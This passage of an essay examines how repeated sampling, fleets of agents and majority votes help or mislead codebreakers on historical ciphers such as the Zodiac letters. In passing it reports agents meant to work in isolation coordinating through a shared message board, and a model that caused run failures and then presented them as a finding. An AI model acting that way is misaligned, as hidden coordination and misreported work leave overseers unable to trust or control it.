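5. All 63 symbols occur in those nine rows, so the team had the whole key. They applied it to the other rows, where some of the text was still garbled, and traced the trouble to a skipped sign, two words that the killer had left out of the rearrangement, and words written backwards.

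The reading order turned out to be one row down and two columns to the right at each step, wrapping around at the edges of each section.

Fragments like these were not unusual in the program's output, and Oranchak and colleagues noticed this set because it sounded like the killer's letters. Resemblance alone would be weak evidence, for the reasons that apply to Urquhart's politics. The later steps provided much stronger evidence. The team had not used the lower rows to find the key, yet the key decrypted them into readable text after a few specific corrections. The message also denies that its writer was the man on "the TV show". Seventeen days before the killer mailed the cipher, a caller claiming to be the Zodiac had told a television program that he didn't want to go to the gas chamber. The FBI's codebreaking unit received the solution on 5 December and verified it independently. Von zur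 Gathen separately estimated the unicity distance at 152 signs or fewer, allowing for the sections, rearrangements and misspellings.

The search also shows that a check can miss a correct attempt. In May 2020 Van Eycke proposed an arrangement very close to the right one, but AZdecrypt could not decrypt it because of the killer's mistakes. If a check misses half of all correct attempts at random, the user needs about twice as many attempts. But a program that scores an arrangement poorly once will probably do so again, so repeating the run is useless until someone improves the program. Van Eycke had released improved versions by the time Oranchak and Blake reran the queue.

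### Repeated sampling from language models

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used this to test how far repetition could take fairly weak models. They called the share of problems with at least one correct attempt coverage, which is pass@k averaged over the problems. The last column of this table gives what pass@k would have been if every problem had been equally hard:

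| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts | If equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% after 10,000 | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% after 10,000 | Nearly 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software repairs | 15.9% | 56% after 250 | Nearly 100% |

The gains were large, but far smaller than expected from the simple formula. Repeated attempts solved 56 percent of the software repairs, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system of the time. But no model in the Pythia family solved any of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

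For a codebreaker, the most useful part of the experiment is the comparison between how often a model produces a correct answer and how often that answer can be picked out. Running tests can show whether a software repair is correct, but the mathematics problems had no such test. When Llama-3-8B, now a very old model, made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 82.9 percent of the problems. With 10,000 attempts, the figure was 98.4 percent. But the best method of choosing a final answer, whether by majority vote or with a scoring model, was right for only 40.5 percent of the problems with 100 attempts and 41.4 percent with 10,000.

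The gap persists in newer work. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage on a difficult set of problems from 60.3 to 68.9 percent. But when a trained verifier helped choose the answer, accuracy only went from 37.9 to 38.0 percent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that the two figures differ because coverage depends on what the model could ever produce, while a vote depends on whether its most common answer is correct. More attempts produce rare correct answers, but only a check can pick them out. The paper notes that few fields have a sound check, and lists program tests, proof assistants and answer keys as examples. A solution to a cipher with a fixed method can also be checked this reliably if the cipher is long enough.

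*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that when a model solves a problem in steps, a check on finished answers may be little help along the way. The Zodiac search succeeded because AZdecrypt could give a good score to a text that was only 23 percent readable. Paradigm's checker would have rejected that text like any other wrong answer. Anyone running many attempts at K4 therefore needs a rough score to decide which partial results to pursue, and can save the checker for the end.

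### Fleets of agents in mathematics and cryptography

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture is that any network in which no single connection holds two parts together has a collection of loops that covers every connection exactly twice. The model used 64 subagents in parallel and took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

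OpenAI's published instructions to the model, *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*, told the agents to begin with a wide range of approaches rather than make 64 copies of one attempt. Most agents were not to learn which approach was currently the favorite, so that they would not all settle on the same attractive but incomplete idea. The coordinating agent had to keep a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea, and move agents away from crowded ones. When an approach stalled at a gap as hard as the original problem, the agents could return to it only with a new idea. Other agents were to check each proposed proof for specific faults, such as circular reasoning or treating a route as a loop when it used the same connection twice.

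Because the agents exchanged results, their attempts were not independent, and pass@64 does not describe them. One run also cannot show how much the number of agents contributed. The proof is short and uses known methods, so a single agent might have found it with more time. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that combining many communicating agents is a known way to reduce false proofs. That seems right, but hostile reviewers that run on the same model may miss the same errors. Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, provides a better check because it is separate from the agents. Spencer's *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!* explains that OpenAI also released a Lean version of the proof, so people need to confirm only that the formal statement matches the original conjecture.

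A codebreaker could borrow much of this. Agents could start with different methods and languages, and reviewers could look for skipped signs or silent changes to the transcription. But it would be dangerous to copy OpenAI's instruction to assume that a complete proof existed and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. With Lean as the check, the worst likely result was wasted time. With a short cipher, or one with no message, a similar instruction would encourage agents to produce a reading anyway.

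Anthropic used parallel agents to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack significantly weakens the scheme. The work took 60 hours and was supervised by one researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, according to Security Affairs' *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research*. Two agents examined the same idea in parallel. One rejected it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. A single agent that judged the idea infeasible might have abandoned it.

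Agents can also work in succession. *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* describes a session with no parallel agents, in which the agent's first task was to read what earlier agents had found. This avoids repeated work, but an early mistake can mislead every later agent. OpenAI's rule about hiding the favorite approach reduces that risk but leads to some duplicated work.

Sixty-four agents is a small number compared with the million programs per problem that AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, could generate. But each program was a single short answer, while an agent may search the literature, write code and revise its ideas for hours.

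### Who makes the attempts on historical ciphers

Nobody appears to have published a case of many agents working on one historical cipher. The best-known solutions came from single runs. Church's six-hour run on the letter to Marmont started from an image in a 1969 French Army journal. Jaff's successful run on the Distich used 176,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On the longer cipher, Jaff's agent used a subagent, but only to search online libraries for page images of the book. A commenter on Schneier's post about the Distich concluded that such puzzles are solved "not by brute force, but by patient, structured reasoning".

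That is a fair description of the successful run, but the run came after Jaff had failed with other models and Fable had failed on other ciphers. Meanwhile, many people were trying models on Tomokiyo's list, and only the successes were likely to reach him or the newspapers.

A solution on the first attempt is therefore weak evidence about *p*. Suppose that 300 people each try the same cipher once, with a 1 percent chance apiece. There is a 95 percent chance that at least one of them will solve it, and that person can truthfully report that the model needed only one attempt. Spreading attempts over many ciphers has a similar effect, since a model with a small chance on each of a hundred ciphers will probably solve a few. So a historian who tries Church's method on another letter should not expect the same luck.

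Fleets of agents may be absent from the published work because it is so recent, or because single runs were enough for the easier ciphers. People may also have run fleets privately and failed. The ciphers remaining on Tomokiyo's list are the obvious place to try fleets, although more agents will not help with a message that is too short.

### More, longer or more varied attempts

A user with a fixed budget can pay for more attempts, longer attempts, or more varied attempts. Adding more attempts is easiest, because they can all run at once. If the user instead runs them one at a time and stops at the first success, the expected cost of a solution is (*a* + *v*)/*p*, where each attempt costs *a* dollars to run and *v* dollars to check, and has an independent chance *p* of succeeding.

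The cost of checking can change which model is the better buy. Suppose a cheap model costs $2 per attempt and has a 1 percent chance of solving the cipher, while a stronger one costs $20 and has a 5 percent chance. With a free automatic check, a solution costs $200 on average with the cheap model and $400 with the stronger one. If an expert has to check each reading at a cost of $30, the average rises to $3,200 with the cheap model and $1,000 with the stronger one.

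In Brown and colleagues' software repair experiments, where tests checked the solutions, five attempts with DeepSeek's cheaper model solved 29.6 percent of the problems for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51. On programming contests, however, a larger model was almost always the better use of computing power. When a language model does the checking, some of the budget should go to checking more carefully. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that a tenfold larger budget is best spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions, with about 2.5 times as many verifications of each.

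Published prices usually leave out the failures. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical problems that its model solved. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If there were ninety such failures, the cost per solution was up to $20,000.

Longer attempts are necessary when the work has many steps. Church's agent had to transcribe a poor image before it could look for a key, and 360 one-minute attempts might never have got past the transcription. If so, *p* is zero for short attempts, however many there are. But a long attempt is hard to split up, and an agent that adopts a wrong idea early may spend the remaining hours on it. A success rate therefore means little without the length and type of the attempts. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that longer reasoning, repeated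 sampling and parallel refinement measure different things, even when researchers report them all as pass@N.

Variety matters most when the attempts share an assumption that may be wrong. Suppose 300 agents all work from one transcription, which has a 60 percent chance of being good enough, and each agent has a 5 percent chance of success if it is. The chance of a solution is then just under 60 percent, and a thousand more agents cannot raise it above 60 percent. If 150 agents instead use a second transcription, made separately and equally likely to be good enough, the chance rises to 84 percent. Making that transcription may take someone an evening, which is probably more useful than running another thousand attempts. Variety also helps when the guess about the language or method may be wrong, or when every copy of one model shares a weakness. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reviews research finding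 that results depend on how diverse the agents are as well as how many there are.

Trying more varied approaches leaves fewer attempts for each one, and every method tried adds to the solver's freedom. If 64 agents each test a thousand different methods, the search adds 16 bits to that freedom, and the message must be about five letters longer before only one reading fits.

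## When agreement between attempts stands in for a check

A user may end up with twenty readings of a letter and no key, second document or sealed answer to test them against. The easiest way to choose is to count how many attempts returned each reading, or to ask a model which one is best. Both methods provide some information, but it comes from the same agents that produced the readings, so its value depends on how much those agents' errors differ.

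### The jury argument

Language model researchers call the majority vote self-consistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang and colleagues had a model reason through the same problem many times and kept the most common final answer. The method needs no extra training or answer key. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a vote over forty samples raised one model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

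Using agreement as a check relies on the same reasoning as a jury's majority vote. If 101 jurors are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. The correct answer doesn't need a majority if the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose an agent deciphers a letter correctly in 30 percent of attempts and otherwise returns one of thousands of different wrong readings. In twenty attempts, about six will agree on the correct reading, and hardly any of the others will match one another.

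But if the agent returns one wrong reading half the time, that reading will beat the correct one in about 80% of votes with twenty attempts each, and in about 99% of votes with a hundred. Adding attempts makes the vote more likely to pick the agent's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Ciphers suit the jury argument better than most problems because a key can be wrong in so many ways. Two agents that each picked a scrambled alphabet at random would match about once in 4 × 10²⁶ tries, so luck is not a serious explanation when two agents recover the same long key. They may have derived it from the ciphertext, or they may have taken it from the same web page.

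Comparing attempts is also a good way to find slips. Suppose two agents transcribe the same 300 signs and each misreads 2 percent of them at random. Their transcriptions will differ in about twelve places, which a person can check against the scan. There is only about an 11 percent chance that both agents misread at least one of the same signs. Real misreadings are less random. A second copy of GPT-5.2 would probably confuse the same digits on an enciphered postcard as the first did.

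Attempts can also agree on a wrong key when they share only the ciphertext and the program. Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein restarted the program a million times on a cipher they had constructed, and it found certain wrong keys more often than the best one, so a vote among the restarts would have chosen a wrong key.

### Twelve votes from one bad transcription

A hypothetical letter is written in a diplomatic code in which 39 stands for Spain and 33 for Savoy. The scan is poor, and the transcription has 33 where the clerk wrote 39. Twenty agents work from that transcription. Twelve report that Savoy will send troops, five give up, and three return unconnected fragments. Savoy wins the vote twelve to nothing, although the clerk meant Spain. Re-enciphering the reading would not reveal the mistake either, because the result would match the faulty transcription.

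Suppose each of the twenty agents had made its own transcription, with an independent 5 percent chance of this misreading. The chance that twelve or more would make it is about one in 50 billion. With a shared transcription, one misreading would mislead all twenty, and the chance of that is 5 percent.

Under Bayes' rule, an attempt that returns a given reading multiplies the odds that the reading is right by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting that result if the reading is right divided by the chance of getting it if the reading is wrong. Suppose an attempt returns the reading 60 percent of the time if the reading is right and 5 percent of the time if it is wrong. If the attempts are independent, each one that agrees multiplies the odds by 12, whether it is the first or the twentieth.

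Now suppose that, if the reading is wrong, there is a 10 percent chance that a shared fault lies behind it. In that case every attempt returns it 60 percent of the time, just as if it were right. After *n* agreeing attempts, the likelihood ratio is

0.6ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.05ⁿ)

As *n* grows, the last term becomes negligible and the ratio approaches 1/0.1, or 10. Further attempts cannot push it any higher. This is the probability that the reading is right for a user who started with even odds:

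| Agreeing attempts | Independent errors | 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| 20 | Practically 100% | 90.9% |

When attempts may share a fault, the second attempt adds about five percentage points and the twentieth adds practically nothing. Twelve agreeing attempts out of twenty, as in the Savoy example, also give 90.9 percent. The limit depends only on how likely a shared fault is, so a user who wants more certainty has to make one less likely.

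Attempts can share faults other than a bad transcription. A prompt that describes a letter as "probably French, from an ambassador" will push every agent towards French readings about embassies. If somebody has posted a wrong solution online, several agents may find it, and copies of one model have learned from the same training data. Running agents on separate machines doesn't guarantee independent attempts either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation had coordinated through a shared message board.

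### How often models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies removes some of these common causes, but probably fewer than a user would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. In a larger set of 349 models, on questions with more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

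Pairs from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs in which both models were accurate. The second result is a problem for codebreakers, who will want the most accurate models available. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, had no publicly stated connection but gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, so agreement between those two models would not have been independent confirmation of an answer.

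Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions often coincide because there are few options. Open questions are closer to codebreaking, and Althoubi tested both kinds in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). Althoubi ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3 eight times on each problem, comparing each model with its reasoning mode on and off. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, two wrong answers to the same problem coincided 10 to 14 percent of the time without reasoning and 19 to 26 percent with it. Reasoning increased the overlap in all ten comparisons, across five sets of problems.

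It also made mistakes rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37 to 14 percent on average, which roughly cancelled the harm that more uniform errors did to the vote. Voting is therefore no less accurate overall with reasoning models, but when their samples are wrong, they are more likely to share the same error. The size of this effect may differ in newer and larger models, though I know of no reason to expect their remaining errors to vary from sample to sample.

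High agreement is a weak sign of correctness on hard questions. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate course put each question to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models fifty times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and in 48 percent of those cases the answer was wrong. On 28 percent of the questions, the model agreed this strongly on a wrong answer for every person who ran it. GPT-4.1 is an old model without a reasoning mode, and a few of the answers listed as correct may be mistaken, so the 48 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6.2 Astra.

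The cause of the agreement is more likely to carry over. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated votes by drawing each sample independently while keeping the model's usual tendency toward particular answers on each question. On Ding's data, the simulations reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on wrong answers for GPQA and 59 to 78 percent for AIME. For five newer open models, they reproduced practically all of it. A wrong answer can therefore win without any influence between attempts if the model already tends toward it.

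Voting can raise a model's average score while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured both effects on 198 hard science problems. For a small Qwen model, voting raised accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent but made a correct answer less likely on 56.6 percent of the problems. For a small Llama model, accuracy rose from 27.3 to 31.3 percent, and voting hurt on 65.7 percent. The averages rose because larger gains on fewer problems outweighed the losses. A historian with only one letter to read cannot rely on the average, and has no way of knowing whether voting helps or hurts on that letter.

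### Juries of different models

Agreement is better supported as a check when the attempts come from different models. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found that errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. On 30 AIME problems from 2024, a vote among four different models, each answering once, was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a vote over 32 samples of one of them, Qwen3-235B. Some of that gap could be because the other models were better at these problems, but when Liu matched the panels for size and accuracy, the panels of different models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher.

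Liu also derives a formula for the worst case, in which the whole jury agrees on the same wrong answer:

chance of a unanimous error = *s*ᴹ × (chance that all *M* models err)

Here *s* is the chance that a model picks the most tempting wrong answer when it errs. If four models are each right half the time and their errors are independent, all four err on 6 percent of problems. If their errors have a correlation of 0.47, all four err on 26 percent. With that correlation, all four agree on that wrong answer on 1.6 percent of problems when *s* is 0.5, and on 17 percent when *s* is 0.9. A faulty transcription shared by all the models makes such agreement more likely because it pushes *s* towards one.

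In Liu's tests, a unanimous jury of four models was right 99.5 percent of the time on a standard mathematics set, but only 77 percent of the time on GPQA. The models' shared errors on GPQA came from shared habits, such as reporting a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. Codebreaking probably falls between the two. A whole plaintext can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, but every model prefers common words and famous names, and these preferences can determine how it reads a damaged or ambiguous passage.

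### Asking a model to choose

A judge can select only from the readings it receives. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, ran three open models sixteen times on each of 150 competition problems. When the majority vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the sixteen attempts in only 43 percent of cases, so even a perfect judge could not have selected it in the other 57 percent.

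Real judges are far from perfect, especially when judging their own work. In one of Liu's tests, Qwen3-235B produced twelve candidate answers to each of the 30 AIME problems and then scored them. Its top choice was correct 30 percent of the time, while a simple vote over the same candidates was correct 37 percent of the time. Choosing the candidate that agreed with a panel of different models gave 57 percent, the highest score possible with those candidates.

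Kim and colleagues' data suggest that one reason is shared mistakes. When they used one model's answers as the standard for marking others, each judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated stronger models. An agent that finds Savoy plausible when it solves the letter will probably find it plausible again when it marks the solution.

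Judges may also favor their own writing. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reports a test of this on summaries of articles. A model rated each summary from one to five, and researchers compared the ratings it gave its own summaries with those it gave other writers' summaries. In a separate test, they asked the model whether it had written the summary. A high rating for its own work could be deserved, so the comparison shows bias only if something other than the judge establishes which summaries are better.

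Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased towards their own output, and were sometimes more biased.

A model can also misjudge its own experiments. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra set other models' output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An agent that reviews five hundred failed attempts at a cipher could likewise conclude that there is no message,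 when the attempts failed because of a time limit or a bad transcription.

Weighting answers by the model's reported confidence does not solve this problem. Althoubi tested seven such methods on eight models and five sets of problems, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

Panels of judges have a mixed record. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnosis human experts agreed on. The models' combined verdict scored 0.57 against the experts' diagnosis, no better than the best single model.

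*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports a much better result than the tutoring panel's. Its panel of eleven model judges matched people's verdicts on 96 percent of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5 percent for the best single judge. The two panels' results probably differ because of their tasks. This panel judged whether an answer meant the same as a reference answer, while the tutoring panel had to infer what was going on in a student's mind.

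A codebreaker can apply this by giving model judges narrow questions. A model can reasonably decide whether two readings say the same thing, or list the places where two transcriptions differ. It is poorly suited to deciding which of two unconfirmed readings is right, because fluency will bias its choice. In Urquhart's longer cipher, a judge might well prefer OVERTHRO because it reads more smoothly, although the numbers decipher to CONERTHTO.

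### Making agreement worth more

Separate transcriptions help most when the scan is poor. In the example with a 10 percent chance of a shared fault, twenty agreeing attempts on one transcription gave a 90.9 percent probability that the reading was correct. If a second transcription has its own independent 10 percent chance of leading to the same wrong reading, just two agreeing attempts, one on each transcription, raise that probability to 97 percent. Ideally, a person makes one of the two transcriptions, since two copies of a model may misread the same sign.

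Using different models also helps, but pairing a strong model with a weak one adds little. Ma and Zhang let a second model overrule the first one's vote, and none of their pairs clearly beat the better model alone. Liu warns that a jury of very unequal models may do no better than its best member. It is sensible to use two or three strong models from different companies and to allow for the errors that strong models share.

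Changing the procedure can help as much as changing the model. Ma and Zhang also asked each model for eight more answers, and replaced the vote when at least six of them agreed on a different answer. Eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning hardly ever changed the result. When the model wrote and ran eight programs, they corrected about 2.6 wrong votes per hundred and replaced no correct ones. Ma and Zhang did not establish that running the code caused the improvement, but the result fits the general pattern, since a program and a chain of reasoning are likely to make different mistakes. On a cipher, one agent could search for a key with a scoring program while another works by hand from cribs.

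The agents should not see one another's notes before they finish. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's answer. In the fairest comparisons, the agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their agreement did not track whether they were right. Sharing notes may still help agents find a solution. A user can let most of the agents cooperate and, for an independent check, keep two or three apart with only the scan and a neutral prompt until the others have a reading.

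Finally, the user should compare keys as well as texts. In a simple substitution cipher, the plaintext and ciphertext together determine the value of every sign that occurs. If two agents return the same text but different values for those signs, at least one of them did not get its text by applying its key, and may have found it on the web or guessed it from the history. In a long diplomatic code, differences in rare signs are less worrying, and they show which names are still uncertain. Shared oddities are more suspicious than different mistakes, such as those in the two Perwich solutions. If two keys give the same wrong value to a sign that occurs only once, the agents probably took it from the same place, and the user should count them as one attempt.

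## How many attempts and a weak check produce false solutions

Extra attempts do no harm if the check almost never accepts a wrong reading, as with Paradigm's checker for K4. Most checks on historical ciphers are weaker. A scoring program, a model acting as judge or a hurried historian will sometimes accept a wrong reading, so each extra attempt adds another chance of a false solution.

### What share of accepted readings is true

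Let *p* again be the chance that an attempt produces the true reading, and suppose the check always accepts it. Let *f* be the false acceptance rate per attempt. If the check accepts nothing, the user tries again, stopping at the first accepted reading. The chance that this reading is true is

*p* / (*p* + *f*)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, because failed attempts do not change the odds that an accepted solution is true rather than false. But the chance that the check accepts something grows with the number of attempts *k*. This chance is 1 − (1 − *p* − *f*)^*k*, which approaches 1 even when *p* is zero. If a cipher has no solution and *f* is 1 percent, 300 attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing an accepted solution, which must be false. The chance is also 95 percent for a solvable cipher with a *p* of 1 percent and a perfect check, so a successful search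 alone does not show which case the user is in.

For a harder cipher with a *p* of 0.1 percent, the quality of the check makes this much difference:

| False acceptance rate *f* | Accepted readings that are true | Chance of a wrong acceptance if all 300 attempts run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 3% |
| One in a million | 99.9% | 0.03% |

The share of accepted readings that are false depends only on the ratio of *p* to *f*, so a check that is good enough for an easy cipher may be useless for a hard one. If *p* falls to one in 100,000, even the check in the last row leaves 9 percent of accepted readings false.

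The number of attempts does matter when the user doesn't know whether the cipher is solvable. Suppose the cipher has an even chance of being solvable, *p* is 1 percent if it is, and *f* is 0.1 percent either way. A reading accepted on the first attempt then has an 83 percent chance of being true. If the user is willing to make up to 300 attempts, an accepted reading has a 72 percent chance of being true, and with up to 3,000 the chance is 47 percent. Solvable ciphers tend to be solved in the early attempts, so a reading accepted later is more likely to be false.

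Stopping at the first accepted reading also hides evidence that the check is too weak. If the cipher is insoluble and *f* is 1 percent, a user who completes all 300 attempts has an 80 percent chance of getting two or more accepted readings, which will usually contradict each other.

The attempts can come from different users. If a thousand people each make ten attempts at a famous insoluble cipher, and *f* is 0.1 percent, about ten people will have a false solution.

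### An experiment with weak tests

Computer code is convenient for measuring false acceptances because researchers can check a program first with a few tests and then with many. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) did this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* with two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each set came with few tests, and other researchers had added far more extensive ones. Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 programs per problem and model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. They used the original tests as the check and the extended tests as the standard for correctness.

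Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. This limits how much repeated attempts can help. If 80 percent of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, more attempts cannot raise its accuracy above 80 percent, so it will never match a stronger model that is right 85 percent of the time on a single attempt. Several of the models could never have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited computing power.

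The share of false acceptances also rose with the number of attempts, for the same reason as in the example of the cipher that may be insoluble. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy problems made up 58 percent of the set, and an attempt at one was correct 87 percent of the time. On the hard ones it was correct 13 percent of the time. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values give the following results for a user who stops at the first accepted program:

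| Attempt | Ends in a correct program | Ends in a wrong program | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

From the third attempt onward, a newly accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right, because nearly all the remaining problems are hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is two, even if further attempts use no resources. If it does ten times as much harm, the best number is zero. In the experiments, when the harm was set at four times the good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared.

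Much of this effect came from problems with poor original tests, and for some models the false share rose only slowly. The models are also old. A newer model will have a higher *p* and probably a lower *f*, but its accuracy still cannot exceed the share of its accepted answers that are correct. The 2026 geometry experiment suggests a similar ceiling outside programming, because doubling the number of attempts barely improved the answers that a trained verifier helped to choose.

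The wrong programs that passed the tests also tended to be worse at things the tests didn't measure, such as following the requested style for naming variables. A second test of an unrelated quality may therefore catch some of the wrong programs that the first one missed. In a claimed decipherment, odd spelling or strained grammar could be a similar sign of a false solution, if the checker doesn't excuse it.

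### The Zodiac killer's 13-sign cipher

In April 1970 the Zodiac killer mailed a newspaper the words "My name is" followed by 13 signs. On 23 December 2025 news outlets reported that Alex Baber, a self-taught codebreaker, had used AI to read the signs as the name of a real man, who they said had also committed another notorious murder. Gruber (2025) noted the same day that he could not find an explanation of the solution, although the description of the case as "irrefutable" depended on it.

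David Oranchak later went through the method in a video. In FindTube's transcript, *Zodiac and Black Dahlia SOLVED! By Sherlock or Charlatan?*, Baber confirms that he started with 71 million candidate names. He removed 94 percent because they did not belong to real people, which would leave about 4.3 million. He then cut the list to a little over 7,000, 184, 35, 14 and finally one.

The name does not fit the cipher as the killer wrote it. In a simple substitution, the name's 1st and 12th letters would have to match, as would its 3rd and 11th, its 8th and 13th, and its 5th, 7th and 9th. Hodel (2026), in *Z13 Reality Check*, points out that the claimed name breaks this pattern. Hodel promotes a suspect of his own, but anyone can repeat this test by hand.

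Baber got round the problem by rearranging the signs before substituting letters. He wrote the first six in the top row of a grid and the other seven backwards in the bottom row, with a blank to fill the gap. He then tried reordering the seven columns, which allows 5,040 arrangements, and says AI found only one that gave a probable name.

Oranchak found many other texts with the same steps, including KNOWN BY NOBODY. If + stands for the killer's crosshairs, 8 for a circled eight and T for an upside-down T, the cipher is A E N + 8 K 8 M 8 T N A M.

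| Step | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the grid | A E N + 8 K – | M A N T 8 M 8 |
| Put the columns in the order 6, 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1 | K N 8 E – + A | M N 8 A 8 T M |
| Replace each sign with a letter | K N O W – N B | Y N O B O D Y |

Two signs stand for N here. The killer's solved ciphers also gave letters more than one sign, although Baber's reading does not need this.

A rough calculation shows how weak the check is. If names were random strings of letters with the frequencies of English, about 1 in 660,000 would have the right pattern of repeats. Allowing 5,040 column orders raises that chance to about 1 in 130. About 30,000 of the 4.3 million names would then pass, or a few thousand if each sign had to stand for a different letter. Names are not random strings, but the estimate is the right order of magnitude, since Oranchak reports finding close to 80,000 names with Baber's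 grid.

Hot Air's *An Amateur Detective May Have Solved Six of California's Most Notorious Murders* (2025) quotes a report that Ed Giorgio, formerly the chief codemaker and codebreaker of the National Security Agency, checked Baber's work and endorsed it, as did two other former NSA mathematicians, Patrick Henry and Rich Wisniewski. They published their analysis in an interactive notebook. Their most striking argument is that the column order comes from a keyword, ELIZABETH, the first name of the victim in the other case. Dropping the first E and the Z leaves LIABETH, and numbering these letters from 1 to 7 and then sorting them alphabetically gives Baber's order, 3457216.

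Oranchak found that ONE GIRL, ON A DESK and TO BE FUN give the same column order as ELIZABETH with two letters dropped, and they do so without dropping any letters. There are 36 ways to drop two letters from a nine-letter word, so the chance that the word can produce a particular column order is at most 36 in 5,040, or about 1 in 140. A match would be impressive if ELIZABETH were the only word the team would have welcomed. But if a hundred names and places from the two cases would have seemed as meaningful, the chance that at least one of them fits could be as high as a half.

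The team also proposed another murder victim's name as the keyword for the substitution, but it accounts for only six of the eight signs. Three of those six matches depend on guesses about which letter a symbol resembles. According to Oranchak, there are at least 2,880 ways to combine such guesses with the usual ways of writing a keyword into an alphabet, and the team tested two.

The claimants reply that critics look at each coincidence in isolation. In the recording that Oranchak quotes, they accept that one can make the cipher yield many names, but ask whether any other name would come with a standard method, a meaningful keyword and an existing suspect. Giorgio adds that real-world constraints can sometimes make a short cipher solvable. Both points are reasonable in principle. If someone had fixed one name and one grid before looking at the cipher, a fit would be evidence for that name.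 The odds against a fit by chance would be at least 130 to 1, and more than 1,000 to 1 if each sign had to stand for a different letter.

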